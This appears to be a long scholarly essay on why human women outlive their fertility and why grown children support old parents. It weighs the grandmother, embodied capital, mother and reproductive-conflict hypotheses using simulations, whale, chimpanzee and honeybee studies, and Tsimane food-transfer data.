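A family that eats more food than it produces needs food from another family, and if the average family has a large deficit over its lifetime, the population can't feed itself. If a mother has births three years apart and stops at 38, her family comes close to breaking even. It runs short while the children are small and has food to spare from about the time she is 45, when her eldest children are starting families. If she had babies until 60, there would be no surplus until she was 68. Stopping at 30 would leave more food, but in these conditions only about half of all children survive to have children themselves, so the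 3.8 births she would have had by then would barely replace the parents.

But the number of births affects the balance more than the mother's age at the last one. Women who give birth every three years until 38 have 6.1 children and a balance of −40. Women who give birth every four years until 50 have 6.5 children and nearly the same balance, −78. A shortage of food can therefore explain why women don't have ten children, but not why they have six close together and then stop. Hagen acknowledges that mothers might have spaced births according to the food available, which would have made late births less of a burden.

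Children's own foraging makes an even larger difference. Kaplan and colleagues gave it little importance, but later studies found that Hadza children often collect more calories on a foraging trip than an adult needs in a day, counting what the children eat along the way. Across 28 societies, children gathered fruit, fish and shellfish at adult rates by adolescence, though they improved more slowly at digging tubers and hunting. In Hagen's families with births three years apart and the last at 38, dependent children together eat 2,077 kilocalories a day and produce 1,399. Without that food, the balance would fall from −40 to about −1,440 kilocalories. These children include everyone under 20 still living at home, so teenagers produce much of the food.

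If children can get much of their own food, their parents need less from grandparents. But a couple in their twenties have no teenagers to help them, and young couples in the simulation usually needed help. Even when adults produced as much as Hadza adults do, only 5 percent of the combinations let a family manage on its own throughout.

Hagen makes clear that his results cannot distinguish between the embodied capital model and the grandmother hypothesis, because the simulation tracks how much food people produce and eat but not who gives it to whom. A grandfather who feeds his grandchildren has the same effect on the totals as a man who gives meat to a young woman in the hope of becoming her lover. Proponents of the two theories disagree about which kind of giving is more common among men. In the embodied capital model, couples feed their joint descendants, whereas Hawkes expects men to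 use surplus food to compete for mates while old women feed their grandchildren.

Aimé and colleagues tried to separate the two theories by varying whether skill and knowledge brought benefits late in life. With both these benefits and grandmothers' help, simulated individuals lived about 22 time units after their last birth. This fell to 1.6 without grandmothers' help, and to 2.1 without the late benefits of skill. The researchers take this as support for the embodied capital model, since Hawkes's account relies more on the strength needed to dig. But the results are just as consistent with skilled grandmothers, because the researchers did not test whether men also stopped having children and helped.

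### Protecting the children already born

According to the mother hypothesis, women stop having babies because a late birth endangers the children they already have. The timing fits human lives well. If a child needs 20 years of care and a woman of 45 can expect to live to about 65, a baby born then is the last she can expect to raise to adulthood. Children also depend on their mothers more than on any other relative, as researchers found in the Gambia.

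But death in childbirth is probably too rare for the risk to outweigh the benefit of having another baby. Suppose, using invented figures, that a woman has three dependent children, and each one's chance of growing up falls by 0.3 if she dies. A new baby has a 0.60 chance of growing up if she survives the birth and none if she doesn't. With a 2 percent risk of dying, she gains an expected 0.98 × 0.60 = 0.588 surviving children and loses 0.02 × 3 × 0.3 = 0.018. The risk would have to reach 40 percent before the loss equalled the gain. The loss may also be smaller for older children, since Gambian children who lost their mothers after the age of two were not clearly more likely to die.

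Late births could do more harm by taking food from older siblings, or by leaving small children with one parent or none. In Hagen's simulation, half of all parents have died by 50. A surviving parent of that age has 1.2 dependent children on average if births ended at 38, and 2.6 if they continued to 60. The psychologist Barry Kuhle proposed that menopause evolved because so many women lost their husbands and had to feed the children alone. But when both parents are the same age in the simulation, the father is the survivor almost as often as the mother, so the argument applies to the death of either parent.

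If the mother hypothesis is right, a woman of 55 was useful mainly to her youngest children. Her grown daughter could still have gained by feeding her, because the daughter's younger brothers and sisters carried many of the same genes. Once the youngest child could manage alone, grown children would have had no reason under this hypothesis to keep their mother alive, unless she also helped with grandchildren.

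### Mothers-in-law and daughters-in-law

Reproductive conflict is competition between generations of females in one group for the resources needed to raise young. The biologists Michael Cant and Rufus Johnstone argued that it could explain why older women stop having babies. Their argument depends on young women leaving home to live with their husbands' families.

Suppose a woman and her son's wife could each have a baby. If only one does, the baby has a 0.60 chance of growing up. If both do, food is short and each baby's chance falls to 0.40. The table shows each woman's gain in inclusive fitness, again with invented figures.

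| | She has no baby but the other woman does | Both have babies |
|---|---|---|
| Mother-in-law | 0.60 × ¼ = 0.15 | 0.40 × ½ + 0.40 × ¼ = 0.30 |
| Daughter-in-law | 0 | 0.40 × ½ = 0.20 |

With these figures, both women do better by having a baby. But if competition pushed each baby's chance below 0.20, the mother-in-law would do better to stop having babies, since the daughter-in-law's baby is her grandchild. The daughter-in-law would still gain by having a baby, because she is not related to her mother-in-law's children. If daughters stayed at home instead, this difference would largely disappear, since a daughter may be as closely related to her mother's next baby as to her own.

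Lahdenperä and colleagues tested the idea in 2012 with records from preindustrial Finland. *Avoidance of reproductive conflict and the evolution of menopause in chimpanzees* (White, Lukas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Finnish study found children were substantially less likely to survive when a woman and her daughter-in-law had babies over the same period. Competition for food or care is a plausible reason. However, a woman who was still having babies when her son's wife began may have lived in an unusual household, so competition may not explain the whole difference.

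Researchers also disagree about whether ancestral women usually moved to their husbands' groups. White and colleagues think they may have, because men in present-day hunter-gatherer groups live with close male kin more often than women live with close female kin. But *Co-residence patterns in hunter-gatherer societies show unique human social structure* (Hill, Walker and colleagues, 2011) found that across 32 foraging societies, neither sex was more likely overall to live with its parents. The argument is weaker if many young couples lived with the wife's family.

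Even if conflict ended women's fertility, it doesn't explain why they then lived for another twenty years. A woman who gave no help after her last birth would leave still more food for her grandchildren if she died. The conflict hypothesis therefore requires another reason for old women to stay alive, such as grandmothering. The two can work together, because a woman who is no longer fertile can help without having fewer children of her own.

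### Long life as a by-product

Women's long lives may instead have been a side effect of selection on men, which the anthropologist Frank Marlowe called the patriarch hypothesis. In his account, once older men could keep their status and father children, selection removed mutations that killed men at sixty, because men who carried them had fewer children. Women inherit most of the same genes, so they lived longer too. Tuljapurkar and colleagues later showed mathematically that late fatherhood could prevent the Wall of Death, the steep rise in mortality expected after reproduction ends, for both sexes.

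*Variation in Male Reproductive Longevity across Traditional Societies* notes that most theories assume men keep having children late in life, and describes Kaplan's view as a rare exception. Even a few late fathers could have some effect on selection for long life. If one man in ten has one more child after his wife's last, and that child has a 0.60 chance of growing up, the average gain in inclusive fitness is 0.10 × 0.60 × ½ = 0.03. That is a third of the 0.09 gained by the imaginary grandmother who helped six grandchildren. But Tsimane men who had another child were most likely to do so within five years of their wives' last birth, so late fatherhood would do little to favour survival at 65. It could have mattered more if ancestral men more often had several wives.

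Selection for long-lived men doesn't explain why women lose their fertility. Morton, Stone and Singh (2013), in *Mate Choice and the Origin of Menopause*, attribute the loss to men's preference for younger women. They simulated 1,000 men and 1,000 women in whom mutations could cause death or infertility from a certain age. When men mated with women of any age, mutations that made women infertile from their thirties stayed uncommon. When men mated only with younger women, nearly all women came to carry these mutations. Older men still fathered children, so most of the mutations that caused early death stayed rare, and women lived on after they became infertile.

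This result follows almost directly from the assumption about men. If no man will mate with a woman of forty, infertility at forty doesn't reduce the number of children she has. The simulation doesn't explain why men would ignore women who could still have children. A preference for young women would make more sense if older women were already less fertile, but then the preference couldn't have started the decline in fertility.

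A simpler possibility is that women outlive their eggs. They have a fixed supply, and if lifespans lengthened for any reason but the supply did not grow, fertility would end well before death. Women and chimpanzees have their last births at similar ages, which supports this idea. But other long-lived mammals remain fertile for longer. Hagen cites a comparison across mammals which suggests that a species able to live to 100 should have its last births at about 60, and narwhals have had calves at 68. So there must be a reason selection did not extend women's fertility as their lives grew longer. Hawkes's version of the grandmother hypothesis gives one, and it is compatible with a long-standing limit on fertility.

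### Whales and chimpanzees as tests

Other species can help separate these explanations because their families differ from human ones. According to *Menopause in nonhuman mammals* (Gidlöf, Engberg and Jakson, 2025), a 2024 comparison of toothed whales by Ellis and colleagues found that females in species with menopause had evolved longer lives without a longer reproductive period. If human menopause evolved in the same way, we need to explain why life lengthened and why fertility didn't. Accounts in which women once had babies until sixty and later stopped earlier would then be wrong.

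Selection on old males doesn't easily explain why female killer whales live long after they stop breeding. Aimé and colleagues note that females usually stop breeding at about 40 but can live into their nineties, whereas males rarely live past 50. Kaplan and colleagues note that male toothed whales don't invest in their offspring. Long life after fertility therefore doesn't always require late fatherhood or food from fathers, though either could still have mattered in humans.

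Old female killer whales help their families. Foster and colleagues (2012) studied their effect on grown offspring, and Nattrass and colleagues (2019) studied their effect on grandoffspring. White and colleagues report that both generations survive better and that old females provide social support and knowledge of where to find food. Old females tend to lead their groups when food is scarce, and losing a grandmother raises a young whale's risk of death most at those times. Killer whales also provide evidence for reproductive conflict, because calves die more often when an older and a younger female breed at the same time. Since mothers help their grown offspring, an old female would be useful even if she had no grandchildren. But help from grandmothers can't be enough to end fertility, because Asian elephants have it too and keep breeding.

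At Ngogo in Uganda, Wood and colleagues (2023) found female chimpanzees that live well past their last births, though grandmothers there give little help. The females' hormones show signs of menopause at around 40, and births end at about 50, as in women. Old females generally live apart from their grown daughters and probably can't tell which infants their sons fathered. White and colleagues also doubt that the mother hypothesis applies, because chimpanzee infants are small compared with the birth canal, and reviews of chimpanzee deaths mention none from complications of childbirth.

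Good conditions may be the whole reason that female chimpanzees at Ngogo outlive their fertility. Repeated epidemics have killed adults in other chimpanzee communities but not at Ngogo, and captive chimpanzees also live long enough to outlive their fertility. If diseases spread by people have shortened lives elsewhere, Ngogo may be closer to how chimpanzees used to live. It may equally be an unusually favourable place, with old females like those in zoos. The Ngogo finding weakens a contrast that Kaplan and colleagues drew in 2010, when the evidence suggested that healthy chimpanzees stayed fertile as they aged, whereas women lost their fertility whatever their physical condition.

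White and colleagues tested whether reproductive conflict could have ended the Ngogo females' fertility. Males stay in the community for life, while about half of females leave at adolescence. A female who moves in starts with few relatives and becomes more closely related to the males around her as her sons grow up. The researchers used DNA to measure relatedness among about 80 percent of the roughly 110 adults, and put the results into Johnstone and Cant's equations. Within subgroups of about 30 adults who often spent time together, the equations predicted that selection would favour continued breeding before about age 40 and restraint after it.

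The striking match with the age at which hormones change depends on White and colleagues' assumption that 90 percent of females leave the subgroup they were born in. They had no data on movement between subgroups. When they analysed the whole community, using the observed rate of 50 percent, the equations predicted restraint at every age, which can't explain why young females breed and old ones stop. The increase in relatedness within subgroups was also small and uncertain. At 65, a female's average relatedness was 0.037 to the males in her subgroup and 0.014 to the females, so it would be about 0.026 to an infant born to two of them. Her own infant is related to her by 0.5, so by a simple count, about 20 more infants in the subgroup would have to survive for each one she gave up. This figure is only a rough guide, because Johnstone and Cant's equations also include later competition for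 breeding places, but it makes conflict alone an unlikely reason for her to stop.

### Why old parents could be useful under several accounts

Many of these explanations are compatible because they deal with different parts of the problem. Takahashi and colleagues, for instance, include grandmothering as one of several changes that led to menopause.

| Account | What it mainly explains | Who gains from an old parent's help |
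|---|---|---|
| Grandmother hypothesis | Long life, and in some versions the end of fertility | Daughters, other younger kin and their children |
| Embodied capital model | Long life and the end of fertility | Grown children and grandchildren, who get food from both sexes |
| Mother hypothesis | The end of fertility and survival until the last child is grown | The youngest children |
| Reproductive conflict | The end of fertility | Nobody, unless old women also help |
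| Selection for long-lived men | Long life | Nobody, unless old people also help |
| Mate choice or limited eggs | The end of fertility | Nobody, unless old women also help |

Some of these explanations can be true together. A limited supply of eggs could have set the age at which fertility ended, conflict with daughters-in-law could have kept that age from rising, and food from both grandparents could have lengthened life. Other explanations are harder to combine. The case for reproductive conflict is stronger the more often young women left home, but their mothers would then have had fewer chances to help them. A woman could still have fed her sons' children. Late fatherhood and help from old parents can both favour long life, but the more of it one explains, the less is left for the other to explain.

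The return explanation of filial care depends on how much a living parent gives, so it doesn't require grandmothers to have caused long life. Suppose both sexes came to live longer because selection favored men who fathered children late in life. An old Hadza woman would still gather food for her family, and her daughter would still lose that food if her mother died. But if women's long lives began as a by-product, the explanation needs direct evidence that old women helped, because their survival would not be evidence that they were useful.

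Unlike the grandmother hypothesis, the embodied capital model extends the return explanation to fathers. Among the Tsimane, a son who kept his father working through his sixties would have helped to feed his own children. But after age 70, the father gave his descendants hardly any more food than he took from them.

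## When supporting an old parent pays in descendants

A Tsimane father in his sixties gives his descendants more food than he takes, so they have less when he dies. His children may still not gain by feeding him, because they could have given that food to their own children. Researchers have published two models to work out when supporting the parent is the better use of the food. In one, support keeps an old parent alive, while in the other it frees a grandmother from foraging so that she can mind her grandchildren.

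### Food that keeps a grandparent alive

Garay, Számadó and colleagues (2018), in *Caring for parents*, restated the biblical commandment to honour one's father and mother as a biological rule that people of childbearing age should share what they have with parents who can no longer have children. They then asked whether families that follow this rule would outgrow families that don't.

Garay and colleagues' model divides each family into children, parents of childbearing age and grandparents. A Leslie matrix, a table of birth and survival rates by age, gives the size of each group one period later. If the rates stay the same, the family eventually multiplies by a constant factor each period, and they take this growth rate as the family's fitness. Grandparents have no more children, so they affect the growth rate only by helping their grandchildren survive.

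The benefit of support therefore comes back by a roundabout path. A parent gives up food and has fewer children as a result, or is less likely to survive herself. The food makes the grandparent more likely to stay alive, and a living grandparent makes the parent's own children more likely to survive. Those children inherit the habit of supporting parents, through genes or upbringing, and go on to feed her when she is old. The habit spreads when:

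a₂₁ × ω₂ × (b − ω₃) > ω₁

- ω₁ is the average survival rate of children.
- ω₂ is the survival rate of parents, who must live long enough to become grandparents.
- ω₃ is the survival rate of grandparents who get no support.
- b is the most that support can do for a grandparent's survival. Since the formula subtracts ω₃ from it, we can read b as the survival rate with full support.
- a₂₁ is how effectively a grandparent's help raises children's survival.

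A simple trade-off leads to the same condition. Suppose a family spends a share y of its resources on a grandparent and its births fall by the same share, while its children's survival rises in proportion to y. If a parent would otherwise have α children, the number who survive is:

α(1 − y) × [ω₁ + a₂₁ω₂(b − ω₃)y]

For a small y, this is more than αω₁, the number without support, only if the inequality holds.

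The table's values for ω₁ (0.45) and ω₂ (0.62), and for ω₃ in the first three rows (0.25), come from a numerical example in the paper. That example uses a fuller model, in which grandparents' help also raises the number of births and separate parameters set the burden of supporting a parent, so the table only illustrates the simple inequality.

| Grandparent's survival without support (ω₃) | With full support (b) | a₂₁ must exceed |
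|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.45 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.60 | 0.75 | 4.84 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | No value is enough |

In the second row, for example, 0.62 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.31, and 0.45 / 0.31 is about 1.45. If a parent gives no help, a₂₁ and the left side of the inequality are both zero, so support never yields a net gain in descendants. There is also no net gain if the parent would have survived without support, as in the last row.

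The required values of a₂₁ are very high. If a₂₁ were simply the amount that a living grandparent adds to a child's chance of survival, it could not reach any value in the table, because the average child already has a 0.45 chance. This agrees with the numerical runs of Garay and colleagues, in which linear costs and benefits did not favour support, but convex benefits and concave costs did.

The shape of these curves matters because an old person's needs vary over time. A bowl of porridge a day during a two-week fever might save a woman's life and take almost nothing from her daughter, while the same food spread over a healthy year would do nothing for the mother. With some cost curves, support evolved in the runs even when neither the support nor the grandparent's help was very effective. Garay and colleagues didn't fit the curves to data from any population, so their claim that the rule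 can spread "under fairly general conditions" is too strong.

As a rough check, suppose a living grandmother raises toddlers' survival by 7 percent, as in the Gambian example, and support raises her chance of being alive from 0.25 to 0.75. Average survival among the toddlers then rises by about 3.5 percent, so the family ends up with more surviving children if support reduces its births by less than about one in 30. A family would lose that many births if it went about 13 percent short of food, according to the curve that Davison and Gurven assume for the effect of hunger. A couple with three children who gave an old woman an equal share of their meals would go 17 percent short.

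By this estimate, they could spare her some food but could not feed her entirely unless other relatives helped. The true limit is probably lower because hunger also kills, and it would be lower still if frail grandmothers harm babies, as the Finnish records may indicate. It would be higher if she helped her daughter have babies sooner.

Garay and colleagues think the argument covers grandfathers too, because few old men get the chance to father more children. A grandfather's help might come later in childhood, for instance when he teaches a grandson to hunt.

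### Feeding a grandmother who minds the children

In Chu and Lee (2013), *On the evolution of intergenerational division of labor, menopause and transfers*, the old woman doesn't need support to survive. Women in this model live for up to three periods, as child, young adult and old adult. Children need both food and minding, and every adult divides her day between foraging and childcare. In slightly altered notation, an old woman's food budget is:

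E₂ + c₂m₂ + T₂ = w₂(1 − t₂) + F

The left side is the food she uses. E₂ is the food she needs to keep herself alive, c₂ is the food each baby requires, m₂ is the number of babies she has, and T₂ is the food she gives to children. On the right, w₂ is the food she could get by foraging all day, t₂ is the share of the day she spends on childcare, and F is food from her grown daughters.

Chu and Lee argue that a division of labour would develop in a particular order. If young women are relatively better at foraging, they forage more and leave the children with the old women. The old women then have fewer babies, and eventually none, which leaves them more time. At that point m₂ and T₂ are both zero and an old woman forages only to feed herself. She can do more childcare only if somebody else feeds her.

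Suppose, with invented figures, that an old woman needs 2,000 kilocalories a day and digs up 400 an hour, so she forages for five hours. Her daughter digs up 500 an hour. If the daughter spends 1.6 hours getting 800 kilocalories for her mother, the mother can stay in camp for two more hours. The family eats as much as before and has 24 more minutes of childcare.

If the two women were equally good at foraging and childcare, as some of the Hadza measurements suggest for foraging, the family would gain nothing from this. But if the mother were so weak that she dug up only 100 kilocalories an hour, the same gift would free eight hours of her time, assuming she had been foraging that long. In this model, support can become more worthwhile as a parent's strength fails, as long as she can still watch a child.

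A daughter would not gain by feeding a mother who was still fertile, because the mother could use the food to have another baby. Chu and Lee assume that older women need more food per baby. Suppose the food for three of the daughter's babies would support only two of her mother's. The daughter's three children would add 1.5 to her inclusive fitness, whereas two full siblings would add 1.0 and two half-siblings only 0.5. Chu and Lee conclude that support for old mothers could evolve only after menopause, when a mother can use extra food only to spend more time on her grandchildren.

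Even then it would be hard for the habit to get started. In the earlier stages, a woman loses almost nothing, because she only moves a little effort between tasks that were about equally worthwhile to her. But food she gives away is an immediate loss. Her sisters may not share her disposition, yet their children would benefit from the grandmother's time as much as hers would. Chu and Lee address this by assuming that a family does better than the old kind as long as at least half of the grown daughters cooperate. They call this assumption reasonable but don't show that it is true, and they acknowledge that in larger and less closely related households the benefit would be diluted and free-riders might take over.

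The evidence from foragers is mixed. In a time-use study that Chu and Lee describe, younger women tended to stay in camp with their children while older women foraged, the opposite of what this model predicts. But the statistical method assumed that childcare declines late in life, so it couldn't have detected a rise. Chu and Lee also quote Hill and Hurtado, who reported in 1996 that old Ache men and women became babysitters once they could no longer do hard physical work, and they cite similar accounts of the !Kung. However, the six Agta grandmothers over 60 whom Page and colleagues observed did hardly any childcare.

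Chu and Lee suggest that daughters evolved an impulse to feed an elderly mother, and that the mother had a much older impulse to look after children, which she could follow more often once fed. In their view, the food was not payment for babysitting. Each woman gives because she cares about the other or about the children, and selection can favour both impulses because together they lead to more descendants.

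### Care that stops when the help stops

Both models compare children who support their parents with children who don't, and leave out children who support a parent only while she is useful. Garay and colleagues assume that support is the same burden whatever the grandparent's age, so a woman of eighty who needs nursing counts the same as one of fifty-five who digs tubers. In Chu and Lee's model, old women can always mind a child.

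Suppose, again with invented figures, that supporting a mother results in 0.02 more surviving children a year while she can help and 0.03 fewer a year once she can't. She can help for 15 years and is then helpless for three.

| What her child does | Gain in useful years | Loss in helpless years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never supports her | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Supports her until she dies | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
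| Stops when she can no longer help | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |

Lifelong support could spread in a population where nobody fed old parents, but it could then lose out to support that stopped once the parent became helpless. The difference between the last two rows is fairly small because she is helpless for only three years, but selection would still act against lifelong support.

Children might also have trouble telling when a parent's useful life is over. A woman of sixty who can't get up may be dying, or she may have malaria and be digging again next month. If she has an even chance of recovering and helping for ten more years, the expected gain is 0.5 × 10 × 0.02 = 0.10, which is more than the 0.09 lost by nursing her for three years at 0.03 a year. Selection could therefore favour nursing sick parents for a long time, though less strongly as recovery becomes less likely.

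Garay and colleagues concede that their rule can't fully explain the commandment, because moral commandments are unconditional, whereas selection favours a behaviour only under certain conditions. They suggest that people may have an innate tendency to honour their parents, which persists today even where those conditions no longer hold. This is possible, but their model doesn't explain why the tendency would be unconditional. An explanation would have to show why a more selective tendency didn't evolve or was outcompeted.

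Lee (2014), in *Intergenerational Transfers, Social Arrangements, Life Histories, and the Elderly*, argues that compensating parents for the food they provided during one's upbringing is inconsistent with leaving as many descendants as possible. He says that such compensation does not occur in nature, though it does in farming and industrial societies. A grown child has already benefited from that food, so supporting a parent can increase the number of descendants the child leaves only if the parent will still provide help.

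### Other reasons to look after a parent

People may have come to support their parents for reasons that have little to do with grandchildren. These explanations make different predictions about how people treat a parent who is no longer useful.

| Why grown children support a parent | What should happen when the parent can no longer help |
|---|---|
| The parent will help with grandchildren | Support falls, unless recovery is likely or the tendency is indiscriminate |
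| The parent is still having or raising the children's siblings | Support falls once the youngest sibling can manage alone |
| A childhood attachment persists | Support continues |
| A norm requires it, or neglect would harm the child's reputation | Support continues while people hold to the norm and can see who breaks it |
| The parent has property to leave | Support continues while the parent controls the property |

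If a young woman's mother has a toddler, food that keeps this full sibling alive can add as much to the young woman's inclusive fitness as food for her own child. Such help is common in human families, and in Hagen's simulation parents in midlife depended heavily on food from their older children. But it should peak while there are small children at home and be much rarer by the time the mother is seventy. So although it could explain why a boy of fifteen fishes for his family, it can hardly explain why a man of fifty looks after his mother.

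Attachment is a more likely explanation for care late in life. Human infants who stayed close to the people who fed and protected them were more likely to survive, so selection would have favoured a strong bond. If nothing ended that bond at adulthood, grown children would still be distressed when the same people were hungry or ill. Children would become attached to whoever brought them up, so a devoted stepfather should get more care than a genetic father who left.

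This explanation is hard to separate from the return explanation because both could be true. An infant's bond with its parents might first have lasted into adulthood by accident, and selection might then have preserved or strengthened it because parents kept helping. Devotion to a parent with dementia fits either explanation. Chu and Lee suggest that people who gave up scarce resources to bury their parents thousands of years ago had emotional motives, which may themselves have evolved. A dead parent can't help, so these burials are evidence that people didn't care only for useful parents, but they don't show how the emotion evolved.

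Norms could produce the same behaviour without any inherited tendency to support parents in particular. Parents benefit from teaching their children to support them, and they have years to do it. An adult who looks after her own mother in front of her children may also be teaching them to look after her later, which the economists Donald Cox and Oded Stark have called a demonstration effect. In a small community, people might be less willing to share food with a man who let his father starve.

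Garay and colleagues include learned behaviour in their model by assuming that people lived so far apart that they learned it almost entirely within the family. A norm that left families with fewer descendants would then die out with those families. If people also learned norms from neighbours and elders, a norm of supporting old parents could spread even if it reduced the number of children in the families that followed it, and old people would have reason to recommend it because they would receive the support.

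Inheritance is another motive. Chu and Lee take it seriously for modern societies, where old people own much of the wealth, but it can't have mattered nearly as much to foragers with few possessions.

Chu and Lee also summarise international data on who supports whom. In several Asian countries with weak public pensions, private support flows on balance from younger adults to the elderly. In most other countries, people over 65 give their younger relatives more than they get, but after 75 they are increasingly likely to get more than they give. If support depended only on usefulness, we would not expect people to receive more of it at the age when they can do least. Attachment and norms both fit this pattern better, although the data cover gifts of money and goods in societies very unlike those in which humans evolved.

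### Care for parents in other animals

Chu and Lee think that humans may be the only species whose adults make sacrifices for their old parents. If an old parent's usefulness were enough to produce this care, we might expect to find it in other species with long-lived grandmothers. Old females of some toothed whale species may guard the young while the mothers dive for food, and sperm whales carry pieces of squid to the surface. If the mothers shared this food with the old females, the whales would closely match Chu and Lee's model, but Lee knew of no evidence that they do. Whale families are very hard to observe, so the behaviour may exist unnoticed.

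Many more animals help parents who are still breeding. Young birds of some species stay at the nest and help raise their siblings, though Lee thinks they do this mainly in return for being allowed to stay somewhere safe. African hunting dogs and naked mole rats also divide breeding and other work, but by dominance or size rather than age. The extreme case is eusociality, in which offspring that mostly don't reproduce help their mothers reproduce (González-Forero and Peña, *Eusociality through conflict dissolution*).

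A honeybee queen in late spring lays between about 850 and 3,200 eggs a day, which together weigh more than she does. She can do this because workers, who are normally her daughters, feed her royal jelly, a rich secretion. When her laying declines, the workers raise a new queen to replace her, a process McAfee, Chapman and colleagues (2025) investigated in *Elevated virus infection of honey bee queens reduces methyl oleate production*. This is dangerous, since colonies showing such signs of queen trouble are about three times as likely to die within the next 50 days, although some of them may have been failing already.

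McAfee and colleagues think that workers detect a queen's decline by smell. When they infected caged queens with viruses, the queens with more virus produced less methyl oleate, one component of the scent that attracts workers. Among queens in working colonies, those with larger ovaries had more methyl oleate, but the amount of virus made no clear difference. Caging queens to limit their laying also shrank their ovaries and reduced their methyl oleate. The scent therefore seems to reflect a queen's ability to lay, whatever has impaired it.

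The researchers then took 30 colonies without queens. Ten got no pheromone, ten got a standard blend of queen pheromones, and ten got the blend with methyl oleate added. Only the colonies with methyl oleate had significantly fewer cells in use for raising new queens than those with no pheromone, though the blend alone reduced the number somewhat. This suggests that methyl oleate helps to keep workers from raising new queens, but ten colonies in each group are too few to say how much it helps.

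Workers can also kill the old queen themselves. *Sperm use economy of honeybee (Apis mellifera) queens* argues that they should start replacing her as soon as her fertility declines, and that they could notice the decline from the number of eggs she fails to fertilise. We might then expect an ageing queen to use more sperm on each egg to delay her replacement.

Other evidence is less clear. In *Impact of Chronic Neonicotinoid Exposure on Honeybee Colony Performance and Queen Supersedure*, researchers exposed ten colonies to two pesticides for six weeks. Workers replaced six of the ten queens within a year, and none of the ten in unexposed colonies. That could mean the pesticides damaged the queens, but the workers also ate the pesticides and may have behaved differently as a result. *Honey bee retinue workers respond similarly to queens despite seasonal differences* reports that workers gave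 queens about the same attention all year, even though the queens' scent changed with the seasons. Those queens were all of fairly high quality, so the workers had little reason to treat them differently. The result still suggests that workers don't react to every change in a queen's scent.

Offspring can stop caring for a mother who is still useful. Giehr and Heinze (2021), in *Queen execution in a monogynous ant*, watched workers of a species with one queen per nest drive out or kill their queens shortly after hibernation. These colonies ended up with fewer workers and less brood, but the workers produced sons for several years by laying unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker is related to her son by one half and to her brother by one quarter, so she can gain by raising sons instead of brothers even if the colony shrinks.

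These insects show that selection can make care for a mother depend closely on what she contributes. They are a poor guide to how humans treat old parents, because a queen who is worth feeding is still producing the workers' siblings. The workers also have more to lose. According to *Viral influence on chemical communication in eusocial insects*, the queen's reproductive capacity determines the workers' fitness, since they leave few or no offspring of their own. Workers that keep a failing queen may lose all of that fitness. A woman who goes on feeding her helpless mother still has her own children and loses only part of their food, so selection against this care would have been much weaker.

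## What small-scale societies give parents who can and cannot work

If people evolved to support their parents partly in return for help, we would expect them to give less to a parent who can no longer work. It is hard to predict how much less, because selection against feeding a helpless parent may be weak, and affection or custom might sustain the care. Anthropologists have measured the food that passes between old and young in a few societies, and they have descriptions from many more of what happens to people who become too frail to look after themselves.

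### Food given to and by the old

In the 1970s the demographer John Caldwell argued that people in traditional societies had many children because wealth flowed from children to parents. In 1994 Hillard Kaplan tested this idea among three South American peoples, the Ache, the Machiguenga and the Piro, and found that food mostly went the other way. Children ate more than they produced until they were nearly adults, and older people helped make up the difference.

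For *Inclusive fitness and differential productivity across the life course determine intergenerational transfers* (2015), Hooper, Gurven and colleagues measured these flows in more detail among 1,254 Tsimane in eight communities. Interviewers asked each family about twice a week, for an average of 14 months, what food its members had produced in the previous two days, who had eaten it and who had received some of it raw. The researchers then subtracted what each person received from what they gave. The last column of the table shows the ages at which people gave significantly more than they received.

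| Giver and receivers | Average net gift (kcal a day) | Highest net gift (kcal a day) | Ages of net giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother to all her children | 177 | 1,042, in her thirties | 20s to 50s |
| Father to all his children | 1,107 | 1,737, in his thirties | 20s to 60s |
| Grandmother to all her grandchildren | 117 | 176, in her forties | 40s and 50s |
| Grandfather to all his grandchildren | 223 | 337, in his sixties | 40s to 70s |

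Grown Tsimane children feed old mothers who can't repay them in food. Mothers in their late sixties and seventies received 474 kilocalories a day more from their grown children than they gave them, and passed about 50 on to their grandchildren. Fathers in their seventies gave their children about as much food as they received from them.

The burden on each child is small. *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*, an overview of the same research programme, reports fertility of nine births per woman. If six of a woman's children lived nearby and shared the 474 kilocalories equally, each would give her about 80 a day, less than a banana contains. Selection against giving so little would be weak even if she did nothing in return.

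These women were probably still useful, though. Hooper and colleagues counted only food that people had hunted, gathered, fished or grown, and left out cooking, food processing and childcare, which Tsimane women do more of than men. Women of all ages produce less of the counted food than men, and husbands gave their wives a net 273 kilocalories a day. A grandmother of 68 who gets food from her son and husks his rice may contribute as much as she receives. The figures show that women stop being net givers of food about a decade earlier than men, but they can't show when old people's work stops being worth the food they receive.

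Hooper and colleagues also tested whether kinship and need together predict who gives food to whom. They started from Hamilton's rule, by which selection favours a gift if:

b × r > c

Here b is the benefit to the receiver, c is the cost to the giver and r is their relatedness. A family with skilled adults and few small children loses little by giving food away, so its c is low. A young couple with four small children gains a lot from extra food, so their b is high. Since r multiplies b, a difference in need should matter most between close relatives and hardly at all between strangers.

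The comparison covers 3,279 pairs of families, each with one older and one younger family in the same community. A family's need is the food it eats minus the food it produces, here predicted mainly from the number and ages of its members. The last two columns show how much the older family's net gift changes when one family's need rises, both in standard deviations.

| Older family's relation to the younger | Pairs | Net gift to the younger (kcal a day) | When the older family's need rises | When the younger family's need rises |
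|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | 157 | 150 | −0.64 | +0.13 |
| Brother or sister | 225 | 113 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Other relatives | 782 | 47 | −0.02 | +0.03 |
| Not related | 2,115 | 49 | −0.01 | +0.04 |

As predicted, need mattered most between parents and their grown children. Parents with food to spare gave it to their children's families, and parents who still had many people to feed gave less. In the few pairs where the parents' household was needier, the model predicts that the children gave food to the parents. Sons in their early twenties, many of whom would have had younger brothers and sisters at home, also gave their parents 278 kilocalories a day more than they received from them.

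The theory explains these gifts better than it explains gifts to mothers past seventy. Hooper and colleagues measure need in calories, so a hungry woman of 75 counts the same as a hungry boy of five. But the b in Hamilton's rule is a gain in descendants, so it is zero for feeding an old mother who gives no help. If children feed a mother that old, either she still does something useful or they have some other reason.

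Relatives may also feed each other because they expect to be fed in return. Allen-Arave, Gurven and Hill (2008) studied food sharing on a reservation where the Ache had settled. Households gave more to relatives than to other people, but they also gave more to households that gave more to them. The researchers concluded that relatives kept sharing because of reciprocity, not because of the benefit to shared genes. If they are right, a parent with nothing to give should gradually drop out of the exchange. However, the study looked at whole households, so it can't show what happened to individual old people within them.

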